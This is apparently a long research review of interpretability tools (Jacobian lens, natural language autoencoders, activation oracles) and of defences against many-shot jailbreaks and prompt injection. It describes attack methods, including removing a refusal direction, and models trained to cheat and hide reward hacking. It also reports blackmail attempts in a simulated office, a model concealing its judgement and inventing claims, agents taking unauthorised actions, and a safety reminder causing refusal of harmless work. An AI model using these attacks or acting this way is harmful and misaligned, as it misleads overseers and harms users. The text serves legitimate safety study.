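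2. Calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream there would change the final-layer state at the same position and at every later position t′. Mathematicians call the table of these rates of change a Jacobian.
3. Average the tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of text. This gives one matrix, J(ℓ), for each layer.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by J(ℓ), apply the model's own output layer and sort the words by score.

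In symbols:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over t′ ≥ t and all passages

scores = LayerNorm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)) · W

Suppose that raising one coordinate of h(ℓ) by 0.1 raises some coordinate of the final state by 0.3 in one passage and by 0.1 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, and the corresponding entry of J(ℓ) is their average, 2. Averaging brings out the words that an activation generally pushes the model towards, rather than its effect in one particular prompt. The logit lens leaves out J(ℓ), which amounts to assuming that later layers don't change the form in which the model stores information.

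The team compared the methods on six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as "spider" for "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens recovered these steps more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens in all six sets. But in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, its readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and those from the last few layers just predicted the next token. The researchers don't know whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

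### Tasks in the readout

When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The readout indicated that the task was counting and included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

Another test is closer to a hidden instruction. The model had to compute 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout contained "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, and then "seven". Nothing in the copied sentence revealed the arithmetic task.

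But a word in the readout doesn't show that the model treats it as an instruction. In tests with sums and everyday concepts, mentioning the item in the prompt put it in the readout on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the item made little difference. Describing it as irrelevant to the task was much more effective at keeping it out of the readout. Similarly, TaskTracker's signal faded after an emphatic warning to ignore instructions in a text.

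A reading at a single token can also miss one of two tasks. When the model had to hold a concept in mind while doing a sum, the two rarely appeared at the same token. If one was in the top ten words, the other was also there 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts.

In another case the team examined, an auditing agent invited Claude Opus 4.5 to look up anything it was curious about, then returned invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. While the model read them, the top words in the readout included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model didn't mention the results in its reply and instead described made-up progress in interpretability. The readout showed a judgement that the model concealed in its reply, but the judgement was about the text and didn't name a task. The planted results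 made false claims rather than giving an order. This result fits Gupta and Tembey's finding that the lens is better at detecting injections that fail.

Finally, the researchers applied the lens to two models that others had trained to have hidden aims. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked for a function to check credit-card numbers and the team made the reply begin with "I", the lens's top words at that token included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". In a comparison model, they were "code", "request" and "prompt". Words suggesting deception were common in the cheating model across 40 ordinary coding prompts. However, they also appeared in an earlier version that had only trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect those documents rather than what the model was going to do.

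The other model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words at the start of replies, even to "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the comparison model, and the logit lens found neither word in the trained model. But in both experiments, the researchers knew the hidden aim when they chose which words to count. Someone who didn't know it might not have worked out what the model was doing from seeing "reward" and "bias" among "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

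### Swapping and removing words

Gurnee and colleagues swap these words to test whether they affect the model's behaviour. Each word has its own direction in the residual stream. They measure how much of an activation lies along each of two directions, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the amounts are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 5. After this swap, the model answers that the animal that spins webs has six legs.

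One experiment came close to overriding a task. The model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. It then read that the last result had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. Words for the appropriate strategy appeared in the readout, and swapping them between the happy and sad prompts reversed the choice in both directions. This is encouraging, but cancelling an unknown instruction would be much harder, because this prompt named both strategies and there were only two possible answers.

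Most of the other swaps changed the input to a task rather than the task itself. After a swap from France to China, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Swaps between countries produced the intended answer in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between numbers failed in all 48. The team notes that a few attention heads carry function vectors, at about the same depth as the heads that spread these word directions between tokens. Applying the lens to function vectors for known tasks would show whether it can name those tasks.

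The model can also perform some tasks without using the words in the readout. The team gave it a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke them at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the team asked how many characters a line had. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden task, and the researchers acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might escape the lens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these word patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal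 activity.

Removing a word from the activations can make a model more likely to say it. In one test, a sentence hinted at a country, such as France, and the model had to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier readable layers made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. The model apparently needed the concept to avoid it. If so, deleting a secret from the activations might make a model more likely to reveal it.

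In a simulated office, Sonnet 4.5 had access to emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When an override removed words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So an override aimed at one idea can remove something that was restraining the model.

### From single words to phrases

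The standard lens has one entry per token, so "blackmail" appears only as "black", and a reader has to work out that "prompt" and "injection" belong together. The list also leaves out how the words relate. "Forward", "invoice" and "refuse" could describe a plan to forward the invoice or to refuse. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of the top words.

The researchers tried two extensions. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words, including words made of several tokens. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it, and the researchers average the model's states at the end of those passages. Someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and the readouts sometimes show the answer without the intermediate steps. The oracle lens writes its own phrases, such as "blackmail him by revealing" in the office test, but it requires training two additional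 models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring models' internals, has since announced a J++ Lens, which it describes as a better Jacobian lens.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations in full sentences. They use two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

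loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. If the description leaves out something important about h, the reconstruction should be worse.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn the guesses back into activations. Without this first stage, some early runs degenerated into garbled text. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor also improves.

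The researchers measure progress by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction explains. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders scored about 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and 0.6–0.8 after full training. The training requires no task labels, but its loss doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". These results led them to faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

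In another case, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, which resembles a hidden instruction. The user asked for a random odd number, but Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The descriptions indicated that the model had registered the reward, suspected a test and was considering both even and odd answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty. They ran the original text z and the edited text z′ through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model:

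Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

They applied this edit only at the closing bracket of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering in a random direction, and its answers were always numbers. Since the edit only changed "reward" to "penalty", it couldn't have worked just by making a particular number more likely. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

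### Fluent but wrong

The verbaliser and reconstructor might develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

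The descriptions can still be false, and they often contained made-up quotations or named sources that were not in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

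These checks concern the text, which anyone can read. Claims about the model itself are harder to test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect those claims. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests generally reduced the share of descriptions suggesting that the model suspected a test, and steering the model towards that suspicion increased the share.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a reason to be more sceptical. The researchers trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with altered warm-start descriptions. In one run, they added to every description a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, because it took up space and carried no information about the activation.

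In another run, Claude wrote descriptions that were false but related to the text. After full training, this autoencoder explained 68% of the variation in activations, compared with 70% for the normal one. But an AI judge that compared its claims with the text found 99.3% of them implausible. Even in the normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the description is true. Paraphrasing the description wouldn't expose false claims either, because the paraphrase would repeat them.

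One explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true details. Claude usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each normal description, which describes the last token, still explained 67% of the variation. Alternatively, the reconstructor may learn what each kind of false claim tends to indicate.

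These results come from one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for it. The post quotes better figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder, whose claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. So a description might be right that an email contains a request about payments but include a made-up recipient and amount.

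### Recovering a secret

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed flaws in reward models, the same kind of hidden aim as in the Jacobian lens experiment. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, one of which was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this.

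An AI agent questioned the model and could use tools. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of the odd behaviours, not just notice the chocolate. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Agents without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

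The advantage depended on which layer the autoencoder read. One trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced terms related to reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through produced terms for individual flaws but not for what they had in common. An investigator wouldn't know in advance which layer to use. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, the autoencoder gave no benefit, because the agent often found the invented study almost immediately. When the agent could search all the training data, it mostly searched data from later stages, and the autoencoder raised its success rate.

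Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with an autoencoder by having an AI agent use one or the other to judge 18 claims about six of Opus 4.6's conversations. An AI judge scored the agent's answers and evidence out of ten. The agent scored similarly with both tools on four of the conversations. On the one with the hidden reward for even numbers, it scored 4.5 with the lens and 10.0 with the autoencoder. On the one with the unexpected Russian reply, it scored 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder. The answer key came from earlier work with autoencoders, which gave the autoencoder an advantage.

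The lens takes much less compute, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per reading. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so using one to read every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. For a long email thread, a monitor might apply the lens first and then an autoencoder at the most suspicious positions.

An investigator with a specific question could use an activation oracle. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Some of the training data came from conversations in which an initial instruction shaped the replies, and the oracle learned to answer questions about the instruction's effects. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a model to help users guess a secret word, such as "tree", without using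 it. The oracle identified both the game and the word.

A direct question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built similar oracles and found that small changes in wording shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises another problem, which is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. In the guessing game, the oracle might have identified the word from the model's hints alone. With a prompt injection, it might repeat a planted command that the model had treated only as data. Its answer would then show only that the command was present, which the investigator could have learned by reading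 the email.

A better test would follow Yu and colleagues in keeping the planted command fixed and varying whether the user authorises it. The oracle's description of the model's task should change with the authorisation. The test should also include a comparison with an ordinary language model that is given the whole prompt but no activations. PRISM's lead over GPT-5.5 does not provide this comparison, because GPT-5.5 was not given the prompt that contained the injection.

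## Many-shot jailbreaks: measuring and reversing the drift

A many-shot jailbreak sets its task through demonstrations, so it need not contain a hidden instruction for an oracle to repeat. Researchers can vary the number of demonstrations and measure how the model's answers and internal state change.

### A regular curve

In tests on Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues found that the attack failed with five demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. They tracked the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. It followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, n:

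−log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α is the speed at which the model learns from the demonstrations, and K is a floor. With C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the value is 4 after one demonstration, 2 after four and 1 after 16. These values correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 14% and 37%.

Harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, gave curves of the same form. Anil and colleagues took this as evidence that the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning work in similar ways, and warned that blocking one might damage the other. The evidence is indirect, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same form. In their own simplified models, two mechanisms both produced power laws.

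The curve doesn't hold for every model. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, found that a similar attack worked on Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B but failed on Llama models. Demonstrations made harmful answers more likely in the Llama models, but the probability levelled off (K in the formula was well above zero), and the models stayed safe even with a very large number of examples.

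### The drift inside the model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured how harmful demonstrations change a model's activations. They kept one harmful request fixed, put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before it, and recorded the activations at the final token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

They plotted these states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They fitted it to harmful and benign prompts without demonstrations, so the two axes mainly separate those two groups. With one demonstration, the states for the fixed request lay in the harmful region. With 16, the states formed a separate cluster on the benign side, and those for 2, 4 and 8 fell in between, in that order.

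The plot shows only two of the thousands of dimensions in each state, so a state can fall in the benign region of the plot and still differ greatly from a benign prompt's state in the other dimensions. The axes also come from short prompts, and a prompt with 16 demonstrations is much longer.

Length alone might therefore cause some of the drift. Ruling this out would require the same plot for 16 harmless demonstrations followed by the same request, which the paper doesn't include. This is a serious possibility because *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which prompts full of harmful questions and answers failed, while harmless ones and even random filler text exposed weaknesses.

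The drift is also hard to match to behaviour. Chen and colleagues give attack success rates only for 32 or more demonstrations, so their figures don't show how often the model complied when its state reached the benign side.

### Fine-tuning or inference?

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning, meaning that reading the demonstrations changes the model's computation roughly as training on them would, although the stored weights stay the same. Their explanation builds on earlier work that expresses the effect of context on a layer as a small change to that layer's weights.

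Let Z(x; θ) be the activation for a request x in a model with weights θ, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the training loss on demonstration i. Subtracting a little of gᵢ from the weights makes that demonstration's harmful answer more likely. For N demonstrations and a small step size η, the paper uses the approximation

Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σ gᵢ) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N) Σ ∇Z(x; θ) · gᵢ

The last term is the predicted shift in the activation. This first-order approximation treats the model's response to a weight change as linear and becomes less accurate as the change grows.

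The left-hand side is the activation of a model after a real training step. The paper defines the activation after reading the demonstrations as equal to this, then expands it. The algebra therefore describes the effect of fine-tuning and can't show that reading has the same effect. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and check whether its activations move in the same direction as when the model reads them.

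The formula also has trouble explaining why the shift grows with the number of demonstrations, which it was meant to do. It divides by N, so it averages the demonstrations' contributions. If each contributes a shift of 0.1, the predicted total is 0.1 for both one demonstration and 16. Without the division, the predicted total for 16 would be 1.6, but the approximation is less reliable for larger shifts.

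Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, describe the process as inference instead. They assume that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that each demonstration is evidence about which one the context calls for. After k harmful demonstrations,

P(harmful mode) = σ(log(λ/(1 − λ)) + k · w)

Here λ is the probability of the harmful mode without demonstrations, w is the average evidence each one adds, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. If λ is 1% and w is 0.5, the probability rises to 7% after four demonstrations, 36% after eight and 80% after 12.

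The tests covered seven models that process both images and text. With the text version of the attack, success against GPT-5.4 rose from 10.8% with no demonstrations to 29.2% with four, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with 12. The rise fits the theory, but it is a weak test because the theory has four adjustable quantities (λ, w and the success rate in each mode) and each series of success rates has only four points.

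With eight demonstrations, jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-5.4 35.7% of the time when all eight were harmful, but only 12.2% of the time when two were harmful and six benign. The lower figure is close to the success rate without any demonstrations, so the benign ones seem to count as evidence against the harmful task.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two modes in the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B. They fitted statistical models with one to four clusters, and the two-cluster model scored best on a measure that rewards good fit and penalises extra clusters. But the hidden states came from Qwen's responses, and refusals are worded differently from harmful answers. The two clusters might therefore reflect two kinds of text, whether or not Qwen had inferred a mode beforehand.

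The two accounts are difficult to separate because a steady drift is consistent with both. However, the simplest form of the inference account conflicts with the power law. In that account, once the harmful mode dominates, each extra demonstration should shrink the gap between the negative log-probability and its floor by a constant factor. Under a power law, the gap shrinks by a constant factor only each time the number of demonstrations doubles. Experiments with up to 12 demonstrations cover too short a range to tell the two accounts apart.

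### Task, harm or refusal

The drift could mean that the model has taken on the task in the demonstrations. It could also mean that the model no longer recognises the request as harmful, or that it recognises the harm but has become less likely to refuse. The drift would measure the induced task only in the first case.

Weakened refusal is a strong candidate because the axes in Chen and colleagues' plot come from nearly the same comparison that researchers use to find the refusal direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculate it as

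r = mean(h for harmful prompts) − mean(h for harmless prompts)

To remove refusal, they delete the part of each state that lies along this direction, with r scaled to length one:

h ← h − (r · h) r

If r is (1, 0) and the state h is (3, 2), removing the component along r leaves (0, 2). Adding a multiple of r to the state instead strengthens refusal, and this works at a single layer, whereas removal has to be done at every layer.

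Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and Qwen2.5-7B with 9.6%. Removing a direction extracted from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages tested. An attacker who can edit activations could do the same, and Todd and colleagues had warned that function vectors could be abused in a similar way.

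Recognising harm and refusing it are separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the following tokens, which the chat format adds before the reply, clustered by whether the model refused. Leaving out these added tokens lowered Llama3-Instruct-8B's refusal rate for harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%.

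The drift measurement is ambiguous because Chen and colleagues say they used the final token of the demonstrations and request, but not whether the chat format's tokens came after it. The drift probably reflects the recognition of harm if that token was the last word of the request, or refusal if it was the last token before the reply.

Other jailbreaks show that either signal can fail. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three attacks on the same two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. An attack that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal was still active. Disguising the request as code suppressed both. During the first two attacks, both signals became strong again while the model was writing its harmful answer, apparently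 too late to stop it.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) offers a better way to measure such changes. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic and form. They put both into the same roleplay and subtracted one average state from the other, which cancels out any effect the roleplay has on both requests.

When the roleplay overcame a refusal, the difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request itself but shrank at the tokens that open the reply. Adding the lost difference back at those tokens restored refusal. The model apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less influence on its answer.

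Nobody seems to have applied this design to many-shot jailbreaks, but it would suit them well. A researcher could put the same 16 demonstrations before a harmful request and its harmless counterpart. If the difference between the two disappeared at the request, the model would have stopped detecting the harm. If it disappeared only where the reply begins, refusal would have weakened.

To detect a task encoding, the researcher could then add the drift to a harmless prompt without demonstrations and check whether the answer takes on other features of the jailbreak's demonstrations, such as their layout. If the drift only suppressed refusal, it shouldn't have that effect.

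The demonstrations may do more than switch off refusal. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations only about discrimination did not get Claude 2.0 to comply with requests about deception. A general loss of refusal should have affected both topics, so the demonstrations may have induced a narrower task.

No published study appears to have extracted a function vector or task vector from harmful demonstrations and tested it as a detector. Such a test would need successful many-shot attacks, attacks that the model refused, and long prompts with harmless demonstrations. The harmless prompts are needed to check whether the detector responds only to length or repetition. Including refused attacks would test whether it detects that the model is about to follow the harmful demonstrations, or only that they are present.

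The closest work extracts vectors from other kinds of jailbreak and uses them to stop attacks. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak and averaged the difference between the states at the last token of the instruction:

v = mean(h with jailbreak − h without jailbreak)

They call v a jailbreak vector. One of their jailbreak types, "few_shot_json", apparently gives the model a few examples in a structured format, so its vector may contain some information about an induced task. But v combines everything the jailbreak changes, including the model's recognition of harm. Effective jailbreaks lowered the models' harm signal in most cases, although larger drops weren't clearly associated with more effective attacks.

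### Stopping the attack

The simplest override is to add text to the prompt. SafeEnd, the defence in Chen and colleagues' paper, appends one fixed example after the user's request, in which a question about bypassing security checks is met with a refusal. This adds about 0.05 seconds of processing time for a prompt with 64 demonstrations and requires no access to weights or activations.

Zhang and colleagues also add text, inserting benign demonstrations just before the request, but only when a separate detector is unsure whether the input is harmful. They leave clearly harmless inputs unchanged and may refuse clearly harmful ones. In their tests, adding eight benign demonstrations to every prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.4.

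Ball and colleagues instead change the activations, subtracting a jailbreak vector at every token in a middle layer. They tested each vector on 20 successful attacks of each type. The table lists these defences alongside MUSE, an existing method that fine-tunes the model on safety conversations. Only the SafeEnd and MUSE results are directly comparable, because every other row used its own attacks and models.

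| Override | Access needed | Attack success | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEnd on Llama-3.1-8B (Chen and colleagues) | Prompt | 63.5% → 4.2% | Needless refusals 9.0% → 9.2% and 8.0% → 8.4% on two tests |
| MUSE on Llama-3.1-8B (Chen and colleagues) | Weights | 63.5% → 25.0% | Needless refusals 9.0% → 28.0% and 8.0% → 17.0% |
| Benign examples when the detector is unsure, Qwen3-VL-8B (Zhang and colleagues) | Prompt and a separate detector | 53.1% → 24.4% | Average score 72.1 → 71.5 |
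| Subtracting a jailbreak vector, four models (Ball and colleagues) | Activations | 100% → 0–13.9%, depending on vector and model | – |

SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary performance. Llama's average over seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8. On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeEnd cut attack success from 39.5% to 3.5%. The rates without the defence are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about how many demonstrations produced them. The main results give 32 demonstrations for both models, but elsewhere in the paper Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 demonstrations, and Qwen rises from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% at the longest lengths.

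Chen and colleagues' explanation for SafeEnd's success is also doubtful. They describe the appended refusal as a training step that pushes the state at the harmful request back towards the safe region. But these models process text from left to right, so text after the request can't change the states at the request's tokens, only those at later positions, including the one where the reply begins.

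The same example left attack success at 58.0% when placed before all the demonstrations, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the end. The formula for implicit fine-tuning adds up the contributions and does not explain why placement would matter. A rival defence that inserted ten refusal examples reduced attack success only to 55.0%, so it was less effective than the single example placed at the end.

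Perhaps the model copies the most recent refusal, or answers the appended question instead of the attacker's. The same example rarely made the model refuse harmless prompts, which is evidence against both explanations. However, those prompts did not follow a long series of demonstrations.

The tests may also have favoured SafeEnd. The questions in the attack demonstrations all began with the same words as the question in the defence's example, which might have made it easier for the model to treat the refusal as part of the series. Chen and colleagues leave attacks that adapt to the defence for future work, and their account gives little reason to expect that one fixed example would withstand such attacks.

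Two other methods change the input or the weights. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) first tested input cleaning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In this method, the company hosting the model removes from the input the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so an attacker can only imitate them in ordinary text. Ackerman and Panickssery then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including normal conversations and many-shot attacks with appropriate replies.

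At the longest attacks that fit (48 demonstrations for most datasets), input cleaning alone stopped the jailbreaks on three of four datasets. Fine-tuning stopped nearly all of them. It also reduced needless refusals, and the model still refused requests it should refuse.

These results partly contradict the 2024 findings. Anil and colleagues reported that safety training made harmful answers less likely at the outset but did not slow the model's learning from demonstrations. Schaeffer, a co-author, writes on his website that fine-tuning therefore only raised the number of demonstrations an attacker needs. Ackerman and Panickssery found that their training flattened the curve itself. For insults, the slope on logarithmic axes went from −0.013 to 0.001, so additional demonstrations no longer helped the attack.

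The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because Ackerman and Panickssery could test no more than 48 demonstrations. On one dataset of harmful questions, the slope after training was still −0.011. They estimate that jailbreaks would return on that dataset at about 256 demonstrations, which is roughly four times as much text as their setup allowed.

Changing the prompt also worked for Anthropic. Schaeffer reports that in one case it reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Like SafeEnd and input cleaning, this method requires no access to activations. The strongest results against many-shot jailbreaks therefore come from methods that don't read or edit a task encoding.

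Subtracting a jailbreak vector from a model's activations can stop an attack, and a vector taken from one type of attack also works against others. The vector from the few-shot type cut the average success rate across all attack types from 100% to between 0% and 6.8%, depending on the model. Part of this effect comes from disturbing the model, since a random vector of the same length reduced success to 57–71%, sometimes because the model produced broken answers. The jailbreak vectors usually led to clear refusals.

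Vectors from very different jailbreaks pointed in partly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting one of these vectors probably restores something that many jailbreaks suppress, such as refusal, rather than cancelling the particular task a prompt has set. Subtraction would therefore be a useful defence but a poor way to identify the task. It remains untested against prompts with hundreds of demonstrations.

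### When the jailbreak stays in the context

Refusing one harmful request may not be enough for an agent, because the jailbreak remains in its context while it continues to act. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, studied this with eight open models in simulated workplaces. They kept the jailbreak prompt in the agent's history in half of the cases and replaced it with a harmless equivalent in the other half, leaving the rest of the history unchanged.

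The researchers stopped each agent just before a decisive action and resumed it twice from the same point. One run began with a neutral reminder to review the remaining work, and the other added an instruction to consider safety and permissions. They call a case persistently unsafe if the agent took an unauthorised action, such as transferring money without permission, in both runs.

This happened in 85.7% of cases with Qwen3-14B but only 1.0% with Qwen3.6-27B. The safety reminder also kept Mistral-Small-24B from completing harmless work in 13.1% of the harmless cases, though the model had finished the same work after the neutral reminder.

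These rates don't measure the effect of the jailbreak, because they combine the cases with and without it. A later experiment in the paper allows a rough separation. It appears to count only the persistently unsafe cases in which the jailbreak remained:

| Model | All persistently unsafe cases | Apparently with the jailbreak retained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 57 | 51 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88 | 65 |
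| Qwen3-14B | 651 | 314 |

If this reading is right, the jailbreak had a strong lasting effect on Mistral and a clear one on Gemma. Qwen3-14B took unauthorised actions about as often without the jailbreak, so its very high rate mostly reflects how it usually handles these tasks. The two columns come from slightly different sets of cases, so the comparison is approximate.

The later experiment tested whether activations could predict these failures. The team copied the last token's state from the run with the safety reminder into the run with the neutral one, at a layer near the output, and measured how much the next-token scores changed. They then compared this effect with and without the jailbreak. The comparison predicted persistently unsafe behaviour on new tasks with an AUROC of 0.702 for Gemma-3-12B, the highest of the eight models, and 0.515 for Gemma-4-12B, little better than guessing.

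## CounterSteer: subtracting the signal that makes text an instruction

Ball and colleagues stopped jailbreaks by subtracting fixed vectors, but only in small tests. The fullest test of this kind of override is *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which targets prompt injection. Russinovich looked for a direction in the residual stream that roughly means "treat this as an instruction" and subtracted it at every token an agent receives from a tool. The agent should still be able to read an email that contains a planted command, but be less likely to obey the command.

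CounterSteer subtracts the signal from every token that came from a tool, harmless or not. The software that runs an agent usually records which tokens these are. The method has no detector deciding when to subtract, so attackers have none to evade, but the subtraction can impair how the model reads ordinary emails and web pages.

### Finding a direction that changes behaviour

Russinovich fits a separate direction for each model, in five steps:

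1. Build paired episodes. Plant commands in tool outputs and vary how much authority they claim, whose voice they imitate, what they ask for and whether the user has told the model to follow the document. Record the activations at each command's tokens and average them.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation for commands the model resisted from the average for commands it followed.
3. Screen the resulting directions. A direction should come out similar when fitted on separate parts of the data (a cosine similarity of about 0.70 or more). It should also separate the two groups at a level of claimed authority left out of the fit, with an AUROC of at least 0.65.
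4. Test the direction on new attacks. Subtracting it has to make the model follow planted commands less often, and adding it has to make the model follow them more often.
5. Refit the direction on the full set of episodes, choose a strength that leaves ordinary behaviour intact, and apply the edit to all tool output.

Before step 2, Russinovich centres the activations within groups of episodes that share a document. Otherwise the direction might reflect a topic on which the model happened to obey more often.

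Step 4 tests both adding and subtracting the direction because almost any large disturbance can stop an attack. A confused model may fail to carry out the attacker's plan, but confusion is unlikely to make it succeed more often. Adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.5% to 82.7% in GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of the five models tested. Random directions of the same size never raised it. Gemma-4-31B already obeyed every command in this test, so its attack success could not rise and only subtraction could be informative.

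### The edit

At a few chosen layers, CounterSteer changes the state h of each tool-output token as follows:

h ← ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of activations along d in the fitting data, and α is the dose. The fraction has length one, so multiplying by ‖h‖ restores the state's original length.

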